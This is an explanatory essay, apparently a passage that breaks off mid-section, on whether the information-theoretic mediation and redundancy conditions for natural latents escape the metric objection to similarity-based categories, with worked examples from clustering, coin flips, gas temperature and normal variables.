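# Do the information-theoretic conditions for natural latents escape the metric objection?

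## What is the metric objection, and what would it take to escape it?

A natural latent is a proposed definition of a concept that different minds can share. The researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell use the name for a variable that accounts for all the statistical dependence among several parts of the world and that an observer could infer from any one of those parts. The species "robin" is a rough example, because it accounts for much of what robins have in common and a single robin is enough to identify it. If such variables exist, two minds studying the same world could arrive at the same concepts without agreeing beforehand on what to look for.

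Part of the appeal of natural latents is that their definition doesn't rely on similarity. Older accounts treat a category as a cluster of similar things, which exposes them to the metric objection. A metric is a rule that assigns a distance, or degree of dissimilarity, to every pair of items. The objection is that which things cluster together depends on a metric someone has to choose, so the clusters are not evidence about real categories. Wentworth and Lorell's conditions use probabilities instead of distances. This may remove the choice or only replace it with a less obvious one.

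### Clusters in thingspace

*The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* (2008), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong, represents each object as a point in a space with a dimension for every characteristic. A robin has one coordinate for its mass, another for its volume, and millions more for the bases of its DNA. Among the world's birds, robins, sparrows and pigeons form tight neighbouring clusters near the centre, with penguins and ostriches further out. In Yudkowsky's view, the word "bird" describes clusters that already exist. But which points are close depends on the metric, and Yudkowsky chose one that matches similarity as humans perceive it.

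Four parcels show how much depends on that choice. Parcel A is 30 cm long and weighs 1 kg, B is 30 cm and 5 kg, C is 32 cm and 1 kg, and D is 32 cm and 5 kg. If we use these numbers as coordinates, A is 2 units from C and 4 from B, so the parcels pair off by weight. If we write the lengths in millimetres instead, A is still 4 units from B but 20 from C, so they pair off by length. The standard clustering method k-means splits points into a fixed number of groups to minimise the sum of squared distances from the points to the centres of their groups. With two groups, it also pairs the parcels by weight when lengths are in centimetres and by length when they are in millimetres.

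| Grouping | Total squared distance, length in cm | Total squared distance, length in mm |
|---|---|---|
| By weight: A with C, B with D | 4 | 400 |
| By length: A with B, C with D | 16 | 16 |

The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation, which removes the units. Here the two groupings then tie, with a total of 4 each. Adding length in inches as a third feature breaks the tie, even though it carries no new information. The distance now counts length twice, so the grouping by length wins with a total of 4 against 8. Yudkowsky's thingspace includes redundant dimensions by design, such as mass, volume and density, any two of which determine the third. More elaborate corrections can remove simple double counting, but in general the distances still change when someone replaces a feature with its logarithm.

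### Goodman and Watanabe on similarity

Nelson Goodman had already made a more general form of this complaint in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972). If two things are more alike the more properties they share, and membership of any class counts as a property, then every pair of things is equally alike. In a universe of three things, any two share exactly two properties, membership of the pair and membership of the trio. With n things, every pair shares 2^(n−2) of the 2^n − 1 properties. Counting only the important properties would break the tie, but Goodman objected that importance shifts with context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, the pilot cares about a bag's weight, and the passenger cares about its owner and destination. Goodman doubted that comparing things by a single ordered quality such as pitch would fare any better, since middle C may be more like the C an octave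 above it than like the neighbouring D. He also held that maps of perceived similarity from psychology laboratories create a standard of similarity rather than reflect an existing one. The same objection applies to the human-fitted metric in thingspace.

The physicist Satosi Watanabe reached the same conclusion by counting predicates, in what he called in 1969 the theorem of the ugly duckling. If birds are described by two yes-or-no features, white and large, there are four possible descriptions. A predicate may be true or false of each, which makes 2^4 = 16 possible predicates, including odd ones such as "white if and only if large". For a large white swan and a small grey duckling, four of the sixteen predicates are true of both birds, four of neither, four of the swan alone and four of the duckling alone. Each count is four because a predicate whose truth is fixed for these two birds can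 still be true or false of each of the other two descriptions, which allows 2 × 2 = 4 predicates. The counts are the same for a large white swan and a small white one. So if similarity is measured by the number of shared predicates, the duckling is as similar to the swan as another swan is. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe proved a general theorem that covers both the ugly duckling and Goodman's "grue", a contrived predicate that applies to green things examined before some date and to blue things otherwise.

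Weighting the predicates avoids the absurd conclusion. Ben Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, considers several ways out and settles on the view that resemblance depends on shared properties, each counted in proportion to its naturalness or importance. That may well be right as an account of resemblance, but it doesn't help someone who hoped to use resemblance to find out which categories are natural, since naturalness is now an input. W. V. Quine (1969) had already noticed this difficulty in *Natural Kinds*, writing that to define similarity by shared properties only reduces the problem to "the unpromising task of settling what to count as a property".

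The dispute continues. The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors models concepts as regions in a geometric space and requires natural ones to be convex, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. Green is convex, but grue is not, because it falls into two separate pieces in a space of colours and times. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, reply that this describes how minds organise things efficiently but does not connect the result to the world. They also repeat a worry that Gärdenfors raised in 1990, that people could make their favourite properties natural by choosing their own space. The worry has force, because green is the concept that falls into pieces if the space has "grue" as one of its basic qualities.

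Goodman's and Watanabe's counts treat all predicates alike and ignore how often things satisfy them together. In a world where large birds are nearly always white, knowing a bird's size helps an observer predict its colour, but counting predicates doesn't capture this. A theory of categories that starts from the probabilities can use that information.

### The exchange between Davis and Wentworth

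Zack Davis's *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (2021), also on LessWrong, did start from the probabilities and still needed a metric. The post argues against the idea that people may redraw category boundaries as freely as diplomats redraw borders. Its main example is a factory that sorts objects by blueness and "eggness", each on an eight-point scale, and by whether they contain vanadium. About 48% of the objects are "bleggs", which are blue and egg-shaped and contain vanadium. Another 48% are "rubes", which score low on both scales and contain no vanadium. The remaining 4% belong to a catch-all class.

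Davis scored a set of categories by expected squared error, the average squared distance between an object and one's best guess about it after hearing its category. With no categories, the error is about 13.63. The labels "blegg", "rube" and "other" reduce it to 1.38, while a rival set with squiggly, gerrymandered boundaries reduces it only to 4.12. Davis acknowledged that the metric behind these figures "was our choice". Someone who does not care about blueness can drop it from the metric, and then the error starts at 6.94 and falls to 0.69 with the first set and 1.81 with the squiggly set. The scoring function in Davis's published code for the post takes a probability distribution and a metric as inputs.

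Davis did not think this lets people define words however they like. In his view, an agent's values determine which features and metric it uses, and the data then determine the categories. People group cyanide with hemlock as poisons because they care about human health, and a mind that studied chemicals without knowing about humans would find the group's boundary squiggly. This argument works against someone who wants to move a boundary for convenience. It gives much less support to the hope that minds with different values will arrive at the same categories, because it allows each mind to use its own metric.

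A simpler case in the post shows how the metric affects which categories count as good. Draw a whole number from 1 to 8, all equally likely. Learning whether it is odd or even rules out half the possibilities, and so does learning whether it is at most 4, so each gives one bit of information. But learning the number's parity lowers the expected squared error only from 5.25 to 5, while learning whether it is at most 4 lowers it to 1.25, which makes size a much better category than parity by this measure.

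Wentworth objected to the space itself in the comments under *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception*, arguing that there is no canonical thingspace with features already assigned to its axes, and that working out which features to use is most of the problem. Wentworth proposed that "clusters in thingspace" is a metaphor for conditional independence. Two things are conditionally independent given a third if someone who already knows the third can learn nothing more about one from the other. For example, observing one oak helps to predict the next, but not for someone who already knows everything general about oaks. On this proposal, a concept is that general knowledge with as little as possible added to it. Even ordinary clustering fits the description. When a statistician fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cluster, the points in it are independent of one another given the cluster's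 mean and variance, and their closeness becomes a by-product of that independence.

Davis accepted the point and applied it to the post's own examples, arguing that squared error was standard but ad hoc, with no proof that it was the right measure. In the number example, Davis argued, the choice of feature had been "doing all the work". The number 2 is nearer to 3 than to 12342 in size, but nearer to 12342 if all that matters is the remainder after division by 2. The scores for the numbers from 1 to 8 reverse in the same way. If we measure squared error in the remainder, learning the parity removes the error entirely, while learning whether the number is at most 4 leaves it at the initial 0.25.

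Davis's model for escaping the objection was entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A few simple requirements fix its formula except for the base of the logarithm. Davis suggested that some deeper theorem about conditional independence might explain why the spatial picture works, and that the metric would then turn out to be "knowably arbitrary" in the same way. Wentworth thought this basically right, but the comparison sets a demanding standard. Changing the base from 2 to e is harmless because it multiplies every entropy by about 0.69, which never changes which of two things is more uncertain. The objection concerns choices that do change the order, as switching from centimetres to millimetres did for the two groupings of parcels.

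Davis also asked how an AI gets its variables in the first place, which has proved harder to answer. Suppose an AI holds ten observations as pairs of numbers, beginning with (6.94, 3.96) and (1.44, −2.83). It can notice that the points are roughly independent given a particular mean and spread, and form a concept on that basis. But something must first have turned the raw sensor data into pairs. Davis asked whether it is enough to try transformations of a big buffer of camera pixels until some of them reveal conditional independence. "Roughly speaking, yes", Wentworth answered. The AI would look for features that make the pixels conditionally independent, then for higher-level features that do the same for those features, and so on. Another commenter suspected that people come equipped with many rules about which features to look for, and pointed to an image-generating program that learns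 three-dimensional scenes from flat pictures because its designers built in the assumption that pictures come from such scenes. Wentworth's answer also leaves the first choice of variables unexplained, because independence is a relation between variables and the buffer arrives already divided into pixels.

### Measuring dependence without distances

To see whether conditional independence does better than closeness, we need a way to measure conditional independence. Information theory provides a few quantities for this, all in bits when the logarithm has base 2.

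- Entropy is uncertainty about a variable. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and the number from 1 to 8 has 3 bits. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Someone who knows whether the number is odd or even has 2 bits left.
- Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). The number and its parity share 1 bit. Mutual information is zero exactly when the variables are independent.
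- Conditional independence of X and Y given Z means that P(x,y|z) = P(x|z)P(y|z) for all values x and y and every possible z. Suppose that half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. Take one coin without knowing its type and toss it twice. The tosses share about 0.32 bits, since a first head suggests a coin that favours heads. For someone who knows the type of coin they share nothing. In symbols, I(X;Y) is 0.32 but the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is 0.
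- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). It gives the average number of extra bits it costs to encode data from P with a code designed for Q. Using a code designed for a coin with 75% heads on a fair coin costs about 0.21 bits a toss.

Mutual information is a KL divergence. It compares the actual joint distribution of X and Y with the distribution they would have if they were independent but each kept its own probabilities. KL divergence compares two distributions over the same set of outcomes without using any distance between the outcomes. People loosely call it a distance, but it isn't symmetric, and swapping the two coins changes it to 0.19 bits. None of these formulas contains a distance between values, so replacing the numbers from 1 to 8 with eight colours, in any order, leaves every entropy the same. This is why parity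 and size each gave one bit in Davis's example.

### Three tests of escape

The formulas contain no distance, which is a good sign but not enough to escape the objection. The objection applies to any free choice that changes which categories result, and a metric is only the most familiar of these. A definition of natural categories can depend on facts about the world and on harmless conventions, such as the base of a logarithm. It fails if it depends on a choice that anyone could have made differently and that would have changed the categories. Three such choices matter for natural latents, and each gives a test.

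The expression test requires that rewriting the variables, one at a time and invertibly, does not change which latents qualify. For example, we might switch from centimetres to millimetres, replace a mass with its logarithm, or replace numbers with colour names. Clustering by distance failed this test with the parcels.

The partition test concerns how the state of the world is divided into variables, including how much of it goes into each one. Davis's question about pixels belongs here. If two coins that each land heads 90% of the time are tossed independently, their results share no information. The same tosses can also be described by the first result and whether the two results match. This description loses nothing, because the second result follows from these two facts, but its variables share about 0.21 bits. A latent therefore has dependence to explain only under the second description.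 To pass, a definition must give the same latents under every such division, or there must be a reason in the world itself to prefer one division.

The threshold test concerns error. Davis's factory is a toy example in which the objects' features are exactly independent given the category, and Davis warned that messy real data might allow a range of approximate models. Real variables are at best nearly independent, so a usable definition has to allow some leftover dependence and specify how much. The two tosses of the unknown coin pass as independent if the tolerance is half a bit, but if it is a tenth of a bit, a concept of the coin's type is needed to explain their dependence. Unless some principle fixes the tolerance, whoever sets it also decides which concepts exist.

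## What do mediation and redundancy require, and what do they guarantee?

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, justify their two conditions with a translation problem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have studied the same environment and make the same predictions about it. Each explains the observations with latent variables, which may differ because models with very different internal structures can make identical predictions. Quine drew attention to this kind of indeterminacy in 1975. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he uses, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out hers. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent satisfies mediation and redundancy, given some assumptions about what she and Bob already share.

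### The two conditions

Let X1 and X2 be two observables, usually parts of the world far apart in space or time, and let Λ be a latent. Mediation requires X1 and X2 to be conditionally independent given Λ, so Λ must account for all the information they share. In the earlier example, the type of coin mediates between the two tosses. When mediation holds exactly, the joint distribution equals the product P(λ)P(x1|λ)P(x2|λ). When it holds only approximately, the mediation error is the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and that product. With two observables, this equals I(X1;X2|Λ).

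Redundancy requires each observable to reveal Λ on its own. In symbols, there are functions f1 and f2 such that

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1.

Wentworth and Lorell's example of a redundant latent is the colour of a bike in a picture, which any small patch of the bike shows. The redundancy errors are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable. A latent is redundant to within ε if neither error exceeds ε. Low entropy also means that some function of the observable equals Λ with high probability, which a footnote in *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post on the same mathematics, leaves open. By a standard inequality, the chance that the best guess is wrong is at most half the entropy in bits, so an error of 0.1 bits means a wrong guess at most 5% of the time.

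Either condition is easy to satisfy alone. X1 is itself a mediator, because once X1 is known, X2 can't help predict it. A constant is redundant, because its value is known without looking at either variable. Satisfying both conditions is harder, because Λ must account for everything X1 and X2 share, but contain only information that can be determined from X1 alone and also from X2 alone.

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a latent that meets both conditions is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. X1 and X2 are the exact states of the molecules in two regions that are not too close together. Either region alone is enough to estimate the temperature. A cubic millimetre of gas at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 2.5 × 10^16 molecules, and their energies determine the temperature to within a few parts in a billion. Because the molecules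 move chaotically, the details of one region give almost no information about those of the other once the temperature is known.

Both conditions hold only approximately here, and the latent has to be a rounded temperature, because a finite sample cannot determine a real number to infinitely many digits. If the rounding is very fine, a single region is not enough to determine the rounded value. If the rounding is coarse, the two regions share information about the temperature that the rounded value leaves out.

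A commenter on Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) gave an example in which both conditions hold exactly. In its smallest version, X1 and X2 are two-bit strings whose first bits are always equal. That shared bit and the two second bits are independent fair coin tosses. The table gives the probability of each combination.

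| | X2 = 00 | X2 = 01 | X2 = 10 | X2 = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 00 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 01 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| X1 = 11 | 0 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

The natural latent is the shared first bit. Each string determines it, and the strings are independent given its value, so every error is zero. The possible pairs of strings form two blocks, one for each value of the bit, and the latent is the block's label. Wentworth and Lorell showed that every exact natural latent over two observables has this block structure. Redundancy gives a deterministic constraint, f1(X1) = f2(X2), which divides the possible pairs into blocks, and mediation makes X1 and X2 independent within each block.

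The zeros in the table are essential. If every combination of values has positive probability, only a constant can be exactly redundant, and a constant mediates only between observables that are already independent. Noisy data will therefore rarely have an interesting exact natural latent.

The two observables can also be the states of one system at two different times. Suppose a gas molecule bounces around in one of two sealed rooms for so long that its position within the room no longer depends on where it started. The room is then a natural latent between the molecule's starting position and its later one. The table also describes this case if the first bit is the room and the second is the half of the room that contains the molecule. Wentworth and Lorell expect that when any random process conserves one part of its state over some period and scrambles the rest, the conserved part is an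 approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states.

### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The guarantee comes from a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell call "Mediator Determines Redund", where a redund is any variable that satisfies redundancy. The theorem concerns two latents, Λ and Λ′, over the same observables, possibly from different models. If Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is a redund, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

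For two observables the exact proof takes a few lines. Suppose that Λ has the value λ. By mediation, X1 and X2 are independent given λ, so any function of X1 is independent of any function of X2. In particular, f1(X1) is independent of f2(X2). By redundancy both of these equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given λ. For any value a, this means that

P(Λ′ = a | λ) = P(f1(X1) = a and f2(X2) = a | λ) = P(Λ′ = a | λ)².

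Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so each value of Λ′ has probability 0 or 1 given λ. These probabilities add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1, and Λ determines Λ′. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* compares Λ to a pipe. If Λ is the only pipe between X1 and X2, any information present at both ends must have gone through it.

The approximate version replaces certainty with a bound on the remaining uncertainty:

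H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2).

The right-hand side is the mediation error of Λ plus the two redundancy errors of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell prove the result with diagrams, but it also follows from the definitions of entropy and mutual information.

1. Split the uncertainty about Λ′ into a part that X1 removes and a part that it doesn't: H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1). Extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty, so the last term is at most H(Λ′|X1).
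2. Bound the part that X1 removes. X1 shares at least as much with Λ′ and X2 together as it shares with Λ′ alone, so I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2).
3. A variable cannot share more information than it has, so the last term in step 2 is at most H(Λ′|Λ,X2), which is at most H(Λ′|X2). Adding the pieces gives the bound.

The bound can be tight. Let X1 and X2 both record the same fair coin toss, let Λ′ be the result, and let Λ be a constant. The redundancy errors for Λ′ are zero, and the mediation error for Λ is 1 bit. Knowing Λ leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ′, which is the most the bound allows.

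Suppose Λ is a natural latent, so it is both a mediator and redundant. Because it is redundant, every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator. In the table, X1, X2 and the pair (X1, X2) are all mediators, and each contains the shared first bit. Because Λ is a mediator, it determines every other redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable.

Any two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, so they are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in how they label their values. If the conditions hold only approximately, with every error at most 0.01 bits, someone who knows one latent has at most 0.03 bits of uncertainty about the other.

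This is an advantage over clustering by distance, which gave two different answers for the same four parcels. People who start from the same observables and the same probabilities cannot find exact natural latents that disagree. They may find no natural latent at all, since the theorem doesn't guarantee that one exists.

### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example of the bound using a coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median of the flips, then does the same with another 1,000. The median in effect shows whether heads or tails came up more often. The two batches are X1 and X2, the mediator Λ is the bias, and the redundant variable Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

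The mediation error is zero because the flips are independent given the bias. The first batch's median can be computed exactly from that batch, so one of the redundancy errors is also zero. The second batch gives only an estimate of the first batch's median, and summing over all combinations of the 1,001 possible head counts in each batch gives an error of about 0.058 bits. The medians are likely to differ only if the bias lies within about 0.03 of one half. That range has a probability of about 0.06, and within it the median is uncertain by roughly 1 bit, which gives a rough estimate of 0.06 bits for the same error.

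Wentworth and Lorell's general formula counts the larger redundancy error twice, which gives an upper bound of 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, on the uncertainty about the median for someone who knows the bias. They leave it as an exercise to show that tracking the two redundancy errors separately halves the bound to 0.058 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.041 bits, which is lower than 0.058 because someone who has only the second batch is also unsure of the exact bias. The two medians differ in about 1.8% of cases.

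The theorem connects two different variables here, and neither is a natural latent. The exact bias is not redundant, because a thousand flips cannot reveal it to unlimited precision. The median is nearly redundant but a poor mediator. The number of heads in one batch predicts the number in the other well, so the two batches share about 3.9 bits, and knowing the median leaves about 2.9 of those bits unexplained. A low redundancy error therefore does not show that a variable accounts for most of what the observables have in common. Wentworth and Lorell's example of a natural latent for data like these is the bias to some reasonable precision, so its errors depend on the rounding in the same way as the temperature's.

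### Translation between Alice and Bob

The translation theorem applies this result to Alice and Bob. Suppose they agree on the distribution of X1 and X2, and each uses a latent that mediates between X1 and X2. Then Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use if and only if hers is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so any mediator Bob chooses as his latent determines it. Conversely, if every mediator determines Alice's latent, then her latent is redundant. X1 and X2 are both mediators, so Bob may choose either one. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X1 and also a function of X2, which is what redundancy requires. The converse also holds approximately, because if every mediator leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then so do X1 and X2.

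The bound depends on Bob's mediation error and Alice's redundancy errors, but not on Alice's mediation error. So Carol's median would translate just as reliably as a natural latent, and a constant would translate perfectly. Requiring Alice's latent to mediate makes the translated concept worth having. Her latent must then explain everything the two observables share, so she can't obtain the guarantee with an empty concept.

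The converse is less impressive than it sounds because it depends on letting Bob choose latents that no person would use. In the gas example, he could take X1 as his latent, which means using the position and velocity of every molecule in one region to explain what the two regions share. Wentworth and Lorell state that their conditions are the most general ones "absent further constraints", and a limit on the complexity of Bob's latent would be such a constraint. With that limit, Alice might be able to translate latents that are not natural. The claim that natural latents are sufficient does not have this weakness, since a guarantee that covers every mediator also covers the sensible ones.

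The guarantee also holds in only one direction. In the two-bit example, if Bob uses the whole string X1, he can work out Alice's shared bit, but Alice cannot work out his second bit from hers. The theorem shows only that a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two agents who want to talk still have to discover which words refer to which latents.

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientist who works with natural latents could expect them to survive a change of theory, provided that the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and the new one explains all the interactions between those parts. They also suggest that natural latents may be concepts that many kinds of minds would come to use. A system that predicts one observable from another through a narrow channel has reason to keep only the smallest mediator, and one with unreliable inputs has reason to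 track what many of them reveal. They offer this second idea as intuition, and their theorems don't establish it. A mind might hold all the information in a natural latent without representing it as a separate concept.

### What Alice and Bob must already share

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to every combination of values of X1 and X2, though they may disagree about anything else they observe. This assumption is reasonable for two agents who have seen a great deal of the same data, but even small differences between their distributions can sometimes break the guarantee, and the bounds above cover only errors in mediation and redundancy. If Alice and Bob shared the same mistaken distribution, they could also have the same natural latent, and it would correspond to nothing in the world. To count as evidence about real categories, a natural latent has to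 come from a distribution that is accurate as well as shared.

The agents also have to divide the world into X1 and X2 in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell call this assumption crucial, and the two-bit strings show why. Each string contains a copy of the shared bit and a second bit unrelated to any of the others. Alice treats each string as one observable, and her natural latent is the shared bit. Suppose Bob instead treats the two copies of the shared bit as one observable and the two second bits as the other. His observables are independent, so a constant is a natural latent for him, and nobody can recover Alice's bit from a constant.

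This is not a counterexample to the theorem, because Bob's constant does not mediate between Alice's two strings. But the theorem applies only after the agents have agreed on a partition, so it cannot show that one partition is better than another and, on its own, does not help with the partition test.

### Deterministic and stochastic latents

A latent that each observable reveals on its own is a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work mostly used a weaker form of redundancy, which gives stochastic natural latents. With two observables, this form requires only that once one is known, the other gives no more information about Λ. Neither observable has to determine Λ. The errors are I(Λ;X2|X1) and I(Λ;X1|X2). Every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one, because I(Λ;X2|X1) cannot exceed H(Λ|X1).

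A commenter on the post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrated the difference with a cold bathroom, where the mirror fogs and you get goose pimples. To put numbers on this, suppose there are sixteen equally likely temperatures and both things happen at exactly the eight lowest. Someone who has looked at the mirror learns nothing more about the temperature from their skin, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent with no error. But eight temperatures remain possible, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, so the temperature is far from being a deterministic natural latent. The deterministic natural latent is whether the temperature is among the eight lowest. Another commenter pointed out that the example depends on the mirror and the skin reacting at about the same temperature.

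Stochastic latents give a weaker guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell used them in an earlier version of *Natural Latents*, released in March 2025, and noted that adding the result of an unrelated coin flip to a natural latent produces another natural latent. If Bob's latent includes such a flip, Alice cannot work out the result, so she is guaranteed only that his latent contains all the information about the observables that hers does.

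Even this needs an extra premise, that the two latents are independent of each other given the observables. Suppose the observables X1 and X2 are independent fair coin tosses, and Alice's latent is a third toss independent of both. Bob's latent records whether Alice's toss matches X1. Each latent on its own is independent of the observables and satisfies mediation and the weaker redundancy. But the two latents together determine X1, so Alice's latent adds one bit of information about the observables once Bob's is known. Alice can avoid the problem by using fresh randomness to resample her latent from its distribution given the observables. The premise is unnecessary for a deterministic natural latent, because the observables fix its value.

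In the exact case, the deterministic definition misses no concept that the stochastic one would find. Any exact stochastic natural latent is a block label with some noise added, so removing the noise leaves a deterministic one.

The approximate case took much longer to settle. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025, but Harwood and Gillen found that one of its steps could increase the error without limit. Lorell's *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) presented a new proof, written with the help of AI models in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose mediation and redundancy errors add up to at most a constant C times the total for any stochastic latent. Lorell's first value for C was 1,771, and contributors soon reduced it to 96. The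 smallest possible value is at least 1.948, and Lorell expects it to be between about 2 and 5.

The size of C matters because a constant latent is always available as a trivial alternative. Harwood and Gillen point out that a constant has no redundancy error and that its mediation error equals the information the observables share, which is 1 bit in the two-bit example. If C is 96, a stochastic latent over two observables that share 1 bit needs a total error below about 0.01 bits before the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with less total error than a constant.

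## Which changes of description leave the conditions untouched?

Mediation and redundancy depend on the observables only through probabilities, and renaming an outcome does not change its probability. A natural latent therefore remains a natural latent under any invertible change to each observable on its own, such as a change of units. But if a latent varies continuously, as temperature does, the entropy measure of redundancy works only after someone has rounded the latent, and the choice of rounding brings back a version of the metric objection.

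### Why separate redescriptions change nothing

Start with variables that have finitely many values. Replace X1 with Y1 = g1(X1), X2 with Y2 = g2(X2) and the latent Λ with M = k(Λ), where each function is one-to-one. Then "Y1 equals g1(x1)" and "X1 equals x1" describe the same event, and likewise for the other variables, so

P(Y1 = g1(x1), Y2 = g2(x2), M = k(λ)) = P(X1 = x1, X2 = x2, Λ = λ).

The separate and conditional probabilities also match, because they come from adding and dividing these joint probabilities. The mediation error is a sum over all combinations of values:

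I(X1;X2|Λ) = Σ p(x1,x2,λ) log₂ [p(x1,x2|λ) / (p(x1|λ) p(x2|λ))].

Writing the sum in the new variables gives the same terms, perhaps in a different order, so the total doesn't change. The same argument applies to both forms of the redundancy error, H(Λ|X1) and I(Λ;X2|X1), and to the KL divergence that Wentworth and Lorell use as the mediation error for any number of observables.

Continuous variables need one more step, because changing the description changes their probability densities. Cubing a variable multiplies the length of a short interval around x by about 3x², so it divides the density there by 3x². Cubing both observables divides their joint density by 3x1² × 3x2². It divides the product of their separate densities by the same factor, so the ratio inside the logarithm stays the same. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) gives this argument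 for all smooth changes with smooth inverses.

*Beyond Normal* (Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues, 2023) proved that mutual information is also unchanged by any continuous change of description that keeps distinct values distinct, even one that adds coordinates. In the parcel example, adding length in inches to a list that already had length in centimetres changed the clusters. But if a parcel's length and weight together make up one observable, the extra column does not change the information that observable shares with anything else.

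The stretching factors cancel because each involves only one observable. The proof does not cover changes that combine X1 with X2, because the separate probabilities of the new variables then differ from those of the old ones.

Every latent over the old observables therefore has a counterpart with the same errors over the new ones. Two people who describe the observables differently will rank the candidate latents in the same order, and the same candidates will fall within any given tolerance. The conditions therefore meet the requirement of the expression test, which k-means failed in the parcels example.

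### Cubing two normal variables

Suppose X1 and X2 are normal variables with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation ρ of 0.9. They share −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), or about 1.20 bits of information. If both are cubed, their covariance is 9ρ + 6ρ³ and each has a variance of 15, so their correlation falls to 12.474/15, or about 0.83. It falls because correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, and cubing bends the line. The cubes still share 1.20 bits, because anyone who has them can take cube roots and recover the original values. Putting 0.83 into the formula would give 0.85 bits, which is wrong because the cubes are not normal.

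We can check a latent in the same way. Let Λ be a standard normal variable, and let each observable be √0.9 Λ + √0.1 Z, where each has its own independent standard normal noise Z. This produces the correlation of 0.9. The mediation error is zero because only Λ connects the observables. Together they carry about 2.12 bits of information about Λ, while X1 alone carries about 1.66, so the redundancy error I(Λ;X2|X1) is about 0.46 bits. Neither error changes if we cube the observables, the latent or all three.

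Cubing X1 does change how k-means clusters its values. If k-means sorts the original values into three groups, the boundaries fall at about −0.61 and 0.61, and the groups contain 27%, 46% and 27% of the values. After cubing, the extreme values dominate the squared distances, so the boundaries move to about −1.78 and 1.78 on the original scale. Each outer group then contains only about 4% of the values, and a value of 1 moves from the top group to the middle group.

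The proof applies to the true distribution, but a learner with limited data has only an estimate. Czyż and colleagues tested nine ways of estimating mutual information on forty problems with known answers, using samples of 10,000 points. Some methods rely on distances between data points, and one assumes the data are normal. Invertible changes often made the estimates worse even though the correct answer stayed the same. One such change was a spiral twist, which rotates each point around the origin by an angle that grows with its squared distance from the origin. Estimators based on neural networks were accurate up to about 7.2 bits on normal data, but only up to about 2.9 bits after the twist.

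Ranking the data removes part of this problem. *Estimation of Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information Based on Generalized Nearest-Neighbor Graphs* (2010) describes an estimator that replaces each number with its approximate position in the sample. Cubing the numbers preserves their order and so does not change the estimate, but ranking does not protect against the spiral twist, which changes the order of the coordinates. The choice of scale can therefore affect which latents a learner finds in a limited sample, though not which latents satisfy the conditions in the true distribution.

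### Rounding a continuous latent

If a latent is continuous and X1 reveals it only approximately, infinitely many values remain possible, and the entropy form of the redundancy error, H(Λ|X1), is infinite.

Differential entropy, the usual formula for continuous variables, does not solve the problem because its value depends on the units. It replaces the sum in entropy with an integral, h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx. Measuring a length in centimetres instead of metres adds log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. Cubing a standard normal variable lowers its differential entropy from about 2.05 bits to 1.80. The value can also be negative, so choosing a large enough unit could make a latent's redundancy error look arbitrarily small. Mutual information avoids this because it equals h(X1) + h(X2) − h(X1,X2). Cubing two standard normal variables lowers h(X1) and h(X2) by about 0.25 bits each and h(X1,X2) by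 about 0.50, so the changes cancel.

Keeping the entropy form requires rounding the latent. Suppose two thermometers hang in a chamber whose temperature T is equally likely to be anywhere from 250 to 500 kelvin. Their readings, X1 and X2, have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.01 kelvin. Suppose we divide the temperature range into bins of equal width w, and let the latent be the bin that contains T. A reading leaves the bin uncertain only if it falls near a boundary. The redundancy error, averaged over all possible readings, is about 2.61 × 0.01/w bits if the bins are much wider than 0.01 kelvin.

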